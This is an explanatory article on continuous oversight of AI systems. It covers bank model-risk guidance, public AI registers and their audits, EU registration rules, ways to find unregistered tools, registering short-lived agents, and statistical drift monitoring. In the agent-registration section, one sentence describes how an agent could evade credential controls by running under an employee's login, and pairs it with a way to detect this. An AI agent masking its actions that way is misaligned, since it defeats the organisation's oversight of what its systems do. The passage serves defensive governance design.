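# Continuous governance of AI systems: registers, monitoring, escalation thresholds and tests of the oversight itself

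## What is continuous governance of AI, and how does it differ from approval before launch?

Continuous governance of AI means overseeing an AI system for as long as it runs. Under the more familiar approach, approval before launch, a committee or regulator examines a system once, using evidence from its development, and then leaves it alone until someone complains or replaces it. Organisations that practise continuous governance usually keep the review before launch, but they add ways to detect when its conclusion no longer holds.

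Continuous governance has five parts, and each depends on the ones before it. A bank might, for example, use a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. The bank starts with a register, a maintained list of the AI systems it uses, with an owner and a status for each. Banks call this an inventory, and some governments publish registers of their own systems. Staff need the register to know which systems to monitor and what each one is for. The second part is monitoring, the subject of a 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST. The bank collects telemetry, the data that a running system records automatically about its inputs, outputs, actions and faults, and compares predicted defaults with actual ones.

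Monitoring needs escalation thresholds, which are values or events, set in advance, that oblige a named person or body to respond in a stated way. The bank might decide that if actual defaults run 25% above the prediction for two months, the head of model risk must review the model within a week. An oversight body must also have the power to restrict the model, order a rebuild or switch it off. Without a threshold, that body would have to argue over every bad month from scratch, often with the people who most want to keep the model running.

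The fifth part is the oversight test, which checks whether the people, tools and procedures that oversee a system would catch a problem and act on it. The bank could, for example, submit a batch of applications with deliberately scrambled income figures and watch whether the alarm goes off, who receives it and whether that person does anything. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether a year without alarms means that the model is fine or that the alarm is broken.

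### Why a system that passed review can fail later

US bank supervisors addressed this problem well before the current wave of AI. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. The guidance traces the danger to two sources. A model can contain errors, or a sound model can end up in a setting its builders did not have in mind, either because the bank deliberately moves it there or because markets and customers change. A review before launch can find many of the errors, but it can do little about changes that happen later.

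Drift is a change after launch in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome, that can make the model less accurate. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave the example of a bank that changes its lending standards while its credit risk model lags behind. The bank can make a series of costly decisions before it notices the decline, because staff can check the model's output against the real outcome (the ground truth) only when loans go bad. The agencies also warned that in good times loss estimates can grow too optimistic and recent data may contain little sign of stress.

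The people using a system change too. New staff may trust a score more than the staff who took part in the trial, or ignore it more often. The agencies therefore asked banks to track overrides, cases where staff set aside the model's output, and to treat a high rate as a likely sign that the model needs work. A system's purpose can also change. A lender may begin with a score that ranks applicants and later use it to set interest rates. Those rates depend on each applicant's absolute chance of default, which a score can get badly wrong even if it ranks applicants well.

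An AI system can also change after launch because its supplier updates it. A provider is the organisation that develops or supplies an AI system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. A bank that rents a chatbot from an AI company is only the deployer, and the provider may update the underlying model without the bank changing anything. Information about the update is then split between the provider, which knows what changed in the model, and the bank, which sees what happens to its own customers.

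In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC divided the work in much the same way. Banks were to require vendors to provide test results and clearly explain their products' limitations, and to expect vendors to keep monitoring performance and share the findings. Each bank still had to validate its own use of the product, using its own outcomes. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and seeing how much the output changes. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

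### How the parts work together in a bank

Earlier US guidance, including an OCC bulletin from 2000, had concentrated on validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. The 2011 guidance also covered development, use and governance. The agencies explained the wider scope only in general terms, citing their own and the industry's experience over the previous several years. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues more specifically that before the 2008 financial crisis, institutions relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme stress, and too few independent people questioned the results. That explanation fits the date of the guidance. It also fits the new emphasis on governance, since guidance on validation had already been in place for eight years when the crisis came.

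Under SR 11-7, a bank was to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired, with one party in charge of it. Each entry was to give the model's purpose and actual use, any restrictions, its inputs (which might be the outputs of other models), the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. Monitoring was to begin when the model went into use. Staff were to check that data feeds remained accurate and complete, that nobody had altered the code without approval, and that the model's output stayed reasonably close to its benchmarks. The bank was to review each model at least once a year.

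Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what actually happened. The standard example is value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading desk should rarely exceed. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a trading year of 250. If they exceed it on ten days, the model is probably wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to check for clusters, since three bad days in one week point to a different fault from three spread over the year. For models that forecast far ahead, they asked banks to use early-warning measures until the outcomes were known, in addition to the full comparison.

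Banks were to set thresholds for acceptable error in advance. If outcomes consistently fell outside those thresholds, the agencies expected the bank to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. They also recommended running the original and adjusted models in parallel and comparing both with real outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original.

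All this depends on somebody being willing and able to say that a model is bad. The supervisors call this effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. In 2011 they broke it down into incentives, competence and influence. A model's own users cannot be the only challengers, because they are less likely to question a result that favours them. Influence is the hardest to judge from an organisation chart, and the supervisors suggested a more practical sign, which is a record of cases where validation led the bank to change a model or its use. They also said that risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model.

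The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted internal auditors to examine a bank's oversight of its models rather than validate the models a second time. Auditors were to check whether the inventory was complete, whether validations happened on time, whether the bank enforced its limits on model use, and whether validators had the right incentives to report what they found. Auditors who had done validation work were to stay out of the overall assessment. Audit is a form of oversight test, although checking records is a weaker test than planting an error and seeing whether anyone notices.

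### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve published the new text with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps the main ideas: an inventory, ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis, effective challenge, and an internal audit that evaluates the process instead of repeating it. The changes are mostly in how firmly the agencies ask for these practices and which banks they ask.

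| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Common industry practice |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, its importance and the data available |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
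| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Same role, in banks that use audit for this purpose |
| Banks in view | All, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Non-compliance | Examiners often treated the text as binding | No supervisory criticism |

The last two rows have exceptions. A smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may still fall within the guidance. A footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk.

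Another footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions) from SR 26-2, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, such as a conventional fraud score, remain covered. The bank's general risk management is supposed to determine the controls for the excluded systems. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, the agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI.

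Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended this flexibility in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach. She also worried about smaller banks, which have fewer resources but still need to innovate. The law firm Davis Polk partly supports the first argument, writing that examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, contrasts SR 11-7, which was aimed at the risk of using bad models, with a successor that also covers the risk of not using models. A bank that spends an extra year validating a better fraud detector lets through fraud that the detector would have caught.

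Critics reply that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The first American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models poorly and was slowing their adoption, but it raises concerns about what comes after, especially when several agents work in one process and the output of one becomes the input of the next, so that a mistake in one can pass to the next. The stakes may also be rising, since the OCC said in the spring that banks may consider wider use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee later urged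 regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The argument from novelty seems to be a serious objection to back-testing, since there is often no single correct answer to compare a chatbot's output with. It seems much weaker against a register, a named owner or a threshold for suspending a system, because none of these depends on how the model works inside. Rapid change is, if anything, a reason to monitor more, because a review before launch goes out of date sooner.

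Supervisors have since moved some way in that direction. In September state regulators, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems SR 26-2 leaves out. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI in general, following an executive order.) The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple rule-based agent with permission to start payments could call for more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Inventories, thresholds, escalation and independent challenge all reappear. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout,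 and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks.

### How often is "continuous"?

"Continuous" can mean anything from second-by-second logging to a quarterly review, and SR 11-7 set a minimum of one review a year. The right interval depends on how fast a system can do damage and how soon evidence of the damage appears. A bank might log every action of a payments agent as it happens, with an automatic stop, and review a mortgage model each quarter. Defaults take months or years to appear, so checking the mortgage model's accuracy every second would add nothing, whereas a payments agent checked only once a quarter could repeat the same mistake for up to three months.

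## What should a register of AI systems record, and do existing registers stay accurate?

A bank can decide how often to check a payments agent only if the agent is in its register. A register can be a simple spreadsheet, but keeping it accurate takes work, so it should include only fields that support some decision. The table shows an invented entry for a city office that pays rent support to poorer tenants and uses an AI assistant to find missing documents in their applications.

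| Field | Example entry | Decision it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of rent support | Who must respond to an alert |
| Purpose | Flag missing documents; not to judge eligibility | Whether a new use needs fresh approval |
| Affected people | About 9,000 applicants a year, many with limited English | Which groups to test separately, and whom to contact after an error |
| Model and version | Rented language model, version 4.2, with the office's own instructions | Whether old test results still apply |
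| Supplier | A software company, which rents the model from an AI company | Whom to call, and whose updates to watch |
| Data | Application forms, payslips, bank statements | Which privacy rules apply, and which changes in the forms matter |
| Risk class | High, since a wrong flag can delay rent money | How much review the system gets |
| Permissions | Can read files and draft letters; cannot send them | How much harm a fault could do, and what access to cut |
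| Monitoring plan | Staff recheck 50 random cases a week | Where to look for evidence of a problem |
| Last review | 14 September 2026 | Which systems are due for review |
| Retirement date | 30 June 2028, when the contract ends | When to remove access and arrange a replacement |

Purpose and permissions are easy to fill in vaguely, but here both need to be precise. If a manager later asks the assistant to rank applicants by need, a precise purpose shows that nobody approved that use. Permissions matter because a fault wastes a caseworker's morning while the assistant can only draft letters, but if it could also send them, it might wrongly tell hundreds of tenants that their claims were incomplete before anyone noticed.

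Certain events should force the owner to update the entry at once:

- The supplier changes the model. The office records the new version and reruns the tests from the September review, because those results belonged to version 4.2.
- The office gives the assistant a new permission, such as sending letters. The risk class and the monitoring plan then need another look too.
- Another department starts using it, or applicants start submitting a new kind of document.
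- The owner leaves or changes jobs.
- An incident occurs, or the weekly recheck finds too many wrong flags.
- The office switches the assistant off. The entry stays, with the date, so that staff can still trace old decisions.

Software can fill in some register fields, such as the version and the permissions, but a person has to judge the purpose, the affected people and the risk class. If owners update entries only once a year, a change made at a random time will take six months on average to reach the register.

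### Four public registers

Governments have built registers mainly to show legislators and the public where officials use AI. The four best-known registers differ a good deal in legal force and coverage.

| Register | Legal force | What it covers | Who files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal AI use case inventory | Statute and White House memo M-25-21; at least yearly | Uses of AI in federal agencies, with some exceptions | Agencies |
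| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government policy, without a dedicated statute | Tools that strongly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly | Mainly central government departments |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Mainly government policy, aimed at high-risk systems | Algorithms, including ones too simple to count as AI | Government organisations |
| EU database | Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act | High-risk systems in listed fields, and systems whose providers claim an exemption | Providers, and deployers in the public sector |

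The US inventory is the largest of these registers with a recent count of AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses in 56 agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Agencies have remained obliged to report through several changes of policy. CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* traces the 2024 edition to an earlier executive order, a statute and memo M-24-10, while the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 and M-25-21.

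Even so, the count of 3,611 leaves out some of the AI in those agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the exercise, decided that listing every commercial product containing AI individually had become "impracticable". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore set up a second, consolidated category for off-the-shelf products. Agencies must still certify the existence of these products each year. The Federal Reserve's page has separate files for the two categories for 2025 but only individual uses for 2024. If agencies moved some ordinary products out of the individual list, the true growth was larger than the doubling suggests.

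The UK standard provides a template for records, with a short summary in plain language and a longer technical part, and the government publishes the finished records online. Counts from different registers are hard to compare because the units differ. One chatbot could be a single entry for its provider in the EU database and dozens of separate uses in the US inventory.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed in EU registration

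The EU database is the only one of the four that covers private companies in general. Article 49 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*, requires providers to register themselves and any high-risk system listed in Annex III before they put the system on the market. Annex III lists uses in areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems. Private deployers do not have to, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a trial site for the database. The public will therefore be able to find out that a hiring tool is on sale in the EU, but not which private employers use it.

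Most entries will be public and machine-readable under the European Commission's *Article 71*. Only authorities will see the entries for some security-related systems, and safety systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers of high-risk systems to give the purpose, a concise description of the data and operating logic, the countries where the system is available and its status (in service, withdrawn or recalled), and to keep this information up to date. It has no separate field for permissions, the monitoring plan or the last review. Such an entry could help a regulator or a journalist find a system, but it would not give the city office in the example enough information to run its assistant.

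When the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus in 2026, the main dispute over registration was about exempted systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a product covered by Annex III poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must still register it. The Commission proposed dropping that duty, but Parliament and Council restored it with less information required, as the client briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted two fields for exempted systems: the list of member states where the system is available, and a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system "not high-risk", in the original wording kept by Mishcon de Reya.

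The public entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, but will no longer explain why it applies. A company selling software that sorts job applications could tick "narrow procedural task" and describe the product in a sentence, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the claim was fair. The EU points out that the provider must still document its assessment before launch and that national authorities can ask for it. But an authority has to suspect something before it asks, and the deleted summary was the easiest place to find grounds for suspicion. Dropping the list of countries also makes it harder for a national authority to identify the exempted systems in its own market.

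Companies currently have a duty to register high-risk AI systems in a database that is not open, under classification rules that do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties of their providers and deployers, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It did not change the date for Article 49, so the duty to register has formally applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027, according to *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026).

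Many older systems will be missing from the register even after it opens. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the new rules start to apply, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### What auditors found when they checked

Auditors have examined the US and Dutch registers using quite different methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories that 20 agencies compiled for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave full information for every use, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. Some left out required items, such as the stage a use had reached or whether the agency could release details about it, and two listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

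Three more agencies, among them the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said they had no AI uses and filed nothing, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Agencies blamed the poor data on staff mistakes, different readings of the instructions, and staff recording a new stage before the system had reached it. Registers often go wrong in this last way. For example, someone enters a pilot as "in operation" because the launch is next month, but the launch slips and nobody corrects the entry.

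An agency could apparently be counted among the 15 out of 20 for only a few bad entries, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of all entries that were wrong. It can also understate the problem, because an auditor reading an inventory can find a blank field but not a system that nobody listed.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems named by government organisations, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors asked 70 organisations for a fresh list of every AI system they used or had used, and compared the answers with the register. All 70 replied, according to the full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The auditors also interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth, according to the court's slides on the method (2024).

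The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, which included 167 experiments and some systems that organisations had stopped using. About 120 were in use. Even if all 22 or so registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered only about a fifth of the AI in use. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) points out that not every system had to be registered, since the expectation centred on high-risk ones. The result therefore shows that the register is not a complete list of Dutch government AI, but it is weaker evidence that organisations broke a rule.

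Whether organisations followed the rule depends largely on how they classified their systems, and the Court of Audit found an incentive to choose low risk. A higher class brings more duties and closer scrutiny from others. Organisations also said that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, so some of the classifications probably rested on little analysis. The EU's exemption for systems that providers consider harmless creates a similar incentive to understate risk.

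Later US figures show how quickly a register can go out of date, even after a clean-up. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. At least 539 of the 2024 entries, nearly half, must therefore have been new. The report did not repeat the earlier accuracy check, so it doesn't show whether the entries had become more accurate.

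A register can also grow because reporting improves. Asked which explanation fitted the 2025 increase, Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA reported 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. That rise accounts for about 22% of the increase across the whole government, and it seems unlikely that an agency with so many engineers had only 18 uses of AI in 2024. FedScoop also found that agencies differ widely in how they disclose "high-impact" uses, the ones that must meet minimum risk-management practices.

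### Finding systems that nobody registered

GAO and the Dutch auditors relied heavily on what organisations reported about themselves. The Dutch survey also left out military and intelligence systems and the "ad hoc" use of tools such as ChatGPT by individual officials, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). An official who pastes a citizen's letter into a free chatbot may not think of this as using an AI system. To find such uses, an organisation has to compare its register with records kept for other purposes.

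Purchasing records are the easiest place to start. Staff can search invoices, expense claims and licence renewals for AI suppliers and look for a matching entry in the register. This finds most paid tools but misses free ones. It can also miss AI features that a supplier adds to software the organisation already owns, since the invoice may look the same as last year's.

Network logs fill part of that gap. They record which outside services the organisation's computers connect to, so a security team can compare them with a list of known AI services and spot someone using a free chatbot on an office laptop. They cannot show what someone does on a personal phone, and they reveal little about what a chatbot was used for, since drafting a benefit refusal may leave much the same trace as drafting a lunch invitation.

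Account data are more useful for systems that act on their own, because an agent that reads email or changes a customer record needs a login, an access key or a permission that an employee granted. Reviewing those accounts can uncover forgotten systems, such as a meeting assistant that somebody connected to a shared calendar two years ago.

The comparison between the register and other records should run both ways. If a tool appears in the logs but not in the register, somebody should assign it an owner or block it. An entry with no spending, traffic or active account for several months probably describes a system that is no longer in use but that nobody marked as retired.

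Two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose purchasing records contain 60 AI systems, network logs contain 50, and 30 systems appear in both. The purchasing records therefore include 30 of the 50 systems in the logs, or 60%. If they include the same share of all systems, the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 systems, so about 20 are missing. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the lists are independent, but a large paid product is likely to appear in both, while a free tool on a private phone appears in neither.

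Network and account records also expose a lot about how individual employees work, and if the first person found with an unapproved chatbot is punished, others will use chatbots on their phones instead. An organisation that wants an accurate register would probably do better to let staff declare their tools without penalty for a while, approve the harmless ones quickly and offer substitutes for the rest.

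### Registering agents that run for minutes

Short-lived agents are harder to register. Suppose the bank's payments agent starts 40 helper agents each working day to check invoices, and each runs for three minutes. That makes 10,000 agents a year over 250 working days, and nearly all of them would finish before anybody could fill in a registration form.

A workable design is to register each type of agent once and record each copy automatically. A person writes the entry for the type, listing its owner, its purpose, the most access any copy may have and whether a copy may start further agents. When a copy starts, software gives it an identifier and logs its task, its permissions, the agent or person that started it, and its start and stop times. If a payment goes wrong, the bank can trace it from the copy to its type and owner.

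The register becomes much harder to bypass if the bank issues login credentials only to agents of a registered type. An unregistered agent then can't access the payments system, even if nobody has noticed the agent. An agent could still get around this by running under an employee's login, because its actions would look like the employee's. To prevent that, the bank has to require agents to use separate accounts and watch for human accounts that behave like software, for instance by opening 500 files in a minute.

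Identifiers could also help people outside the organisation. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session, and linking it to information that anyone dealing with that instance can look up. They compared this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one plane while information about its model applies to every plane of that type. A shop dealing with an unfamiliar purchasing agent could check who is responsible for it, and an investigator would know whom to contact to shut it down.

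An identifier that anyone can copy is of little use, so the issuer would have to sign it cryptographically. Somebody must also require agents to show one, because the operator of a malicious agent will not volunteer it. Banks and large websites could refuse agents without identifiers, though that would give them considerable power over whose agents can do business. A permanent identifier would also reduce privacy by letting companies follow one person's agent from site to site. Temporary identifiers would reduce this tracking, but the issuer must still be able to link them to a responsible person when an investigator has good reason to ask.

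Existing public registers fall short of this. The Digital Omnibus added a code that covers "Agentic AI", but only to a list of specialisms for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The EU database will count an agent as one system, however many copies its provider's customers run.

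## How can an operator tell that a predictive model has drifted?

The owner of a registered predictive model has to decide what to monitor, which depends on what could change. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes three types of change. A covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs x, for instance when a hospital's patients get older. A prior probability shift is a change in P(y), how common the outcome y is, as with flu in winter. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of the outcome for given inputs, so that the same inputs should now lead to a different prediction.

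An operator can detect a change in a model's inputs without knowing real outcomes, but needs at least some outcomes to detect concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a bank starts advertising to students and its average loan applicant gets younger, the bank can see this within days from the application forms. If interest rates rise and families can no longer afford payments they could afford last year, the forms look the same as before, and the bank can detect the change only from defaults.

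A change in inputs may also do no harm. The model may be just as accurate for students as for everyone else, or the data may have changed while the customers have not. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for a mailing, everybody gains an enquiry and many people look riskier than they are.

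### The population stability index

Banks most often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst takes one input, or the model's score, and divides its values at the time of development into bins. The analyst then counts what share of current customers falls into each bin, keeping the same boundaries, and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

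Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example below, each of four income bins held 25% of applicants when the bank built the model.

| Bin | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest incomes | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Upper middle | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
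| Highest incomes | 25% | 35% | +0.10 | +0.336 | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.105 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a loss in one bin cannot cancel a gain in another. If a bin is empty in one of the two periods, the index becomes infinite, and the analyst has to merge bins.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial change. The example falls just inside the middle band. Yurdakul and Naranjo object in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that banks apply these cut-offs without considering how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

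The PSI depends heavily on the number of customers sampled. Even when nothing has changed, it isn't zero, because two samples from the same population always differ a little. In that case, it behaves roughly like a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this result to check whether software has divided users evenly in an experiment. The average PSI of an unchanged population is therefore about (bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 customers in each sample, the average is 0.18, well above the first cut-off of 0.1. Even with an enormous baseline sample, a bank that checks 100 current customers will exceed that cut-off about 35% of the time, while a bank that checks 1,000 almost never will.

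A bank can use simulation to set its own PSI cut-off in place of the customary ones, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain. It draws many random samples from the baseline shares, each the same size as the current sample, and calculates the PSI of each. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of them exceed. With ten bins, this is about 0.17 for 100 customers and 0.017 for 1,000.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because statistical tests then detect changes too small to matter. In one of their examples, men's share of 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. A bank therefore has to ask whether a change is large enough to matter as well as whether it is real. To measure the size of a change, they suggest the overlap, which a manager can understand without training in statistics. It is the sum, across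 all bins, of the smaller of the baseline and current shares. In the income example it is 15 + 20 + 25 + 25 = 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to move to another bin to restore the baseline.

It also helps to check each input separately. If a change in one input raises the predicted risk and a change in another lowers it, the average prediction may stay the same even though the customers are now quite different.

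### Control charts and cumulative sums

The PSI does not measure accuracy, so the operator also needs some cases with known answers, such as the 50 that the city office in the earlier example rechecks each week. Suppose 10% of its rechecked cases contained an error during the trial. The error rate will vary from week to week by chance, and a control chart helps staff tell this variation from a real change.

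The chart plots each week's error rate against a centre line, here 10%, and an upper limit, usually three standard deviations above it. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal error rate and n the number of cases, so here it is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or about 4.2 percentage points. The limit is therefore about 22.7%, and the office investigates if it finds 12 or more errors in a week. On average, the chart will take three or four weeks to show a doubling of the true error rate to 20%, and about 16 weeks to show a rise to 15%.

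A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds small, lasting changes sooner because it combines results from successive weeks. The office expects five errors a week and might set an allowance of six. Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts six, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. It investigates when the total reaches ten. If five weeks bring 8, 7, 9, 8 and 9 errors, the total goes to 2, 3, 6, 8 and then 11, which triggers an investigation although no single week reached the limit of 12. For a rise to 15%, the average wait falls to about seven weeks. A lower trigger would shorten it further but cause more false alarms.

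A model's accuracy can vary a good deal around a stable level. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose accuracy score stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. Someone comparing only the best and worst stretches could easily have reported a decline or an improvement.

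### When outcomes arrive late or never

Loan defaults take time to appear, so a bank has little ground truth for its recent customers, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at NIST workshops named the lack of good ground truth as a barrier to monitoring. The experts also asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline.

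One partial remedy is to track an earlier outcome that tends to go with the final one, such as a missed payment in the first two months. Another is to pay for some ground-truth labels. A hospital can pay doctors to review a random sample of cases, and a bank can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, accepting some losses to learn whether they repay. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for replacing checks that are often manual and sporadic with tests that need few such labels and have explicit limits on their error rates.

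An operator can also estimate accuracy without outcomes, using the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer for 800 of 1,000 applicants and 70% sure for the other 200. If those percentages are right, it will make about 40 + 60 = 100 mistakes, for an accuracy of 90%. If the next 1,000 applicants split evenly between the two groups, the expected number of mistakes rises to 25 + 150 = 175, and the bank knows immediately that it has a problem. This method can show the effect of a change in inputs, but concept drift makes it misleading because the percentages are no longer right. If interest rates rise and the same families start to default more often, the model will be wrong more often but just as confident, so the estimate will not change.

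Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a similar idea for single cases, in which a monitoring system attaches a confidence level to each output of a radiology model. A low level prompts the radiologist to look again or ask a colleague, but too many unnecessary warnings could tire radiologists and reduce their trust in the system.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

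Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients not used to build the model. They studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared those scores with which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

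The usual summary of such a comparison is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors also spotted many of the cases without help, and only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7%, had an alert from the model but no timely antibiotics from their doctors.

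It isn't clear how much, if any, of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was due to drift. Part of it came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Patients also differ between hospitals, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. The model may never have worked well at Michigan. A hospital can rule out this explanation only by measuring accuracy on its own patients at launch, with a fixed definition of the outcome, and keeping the result as a baseline.

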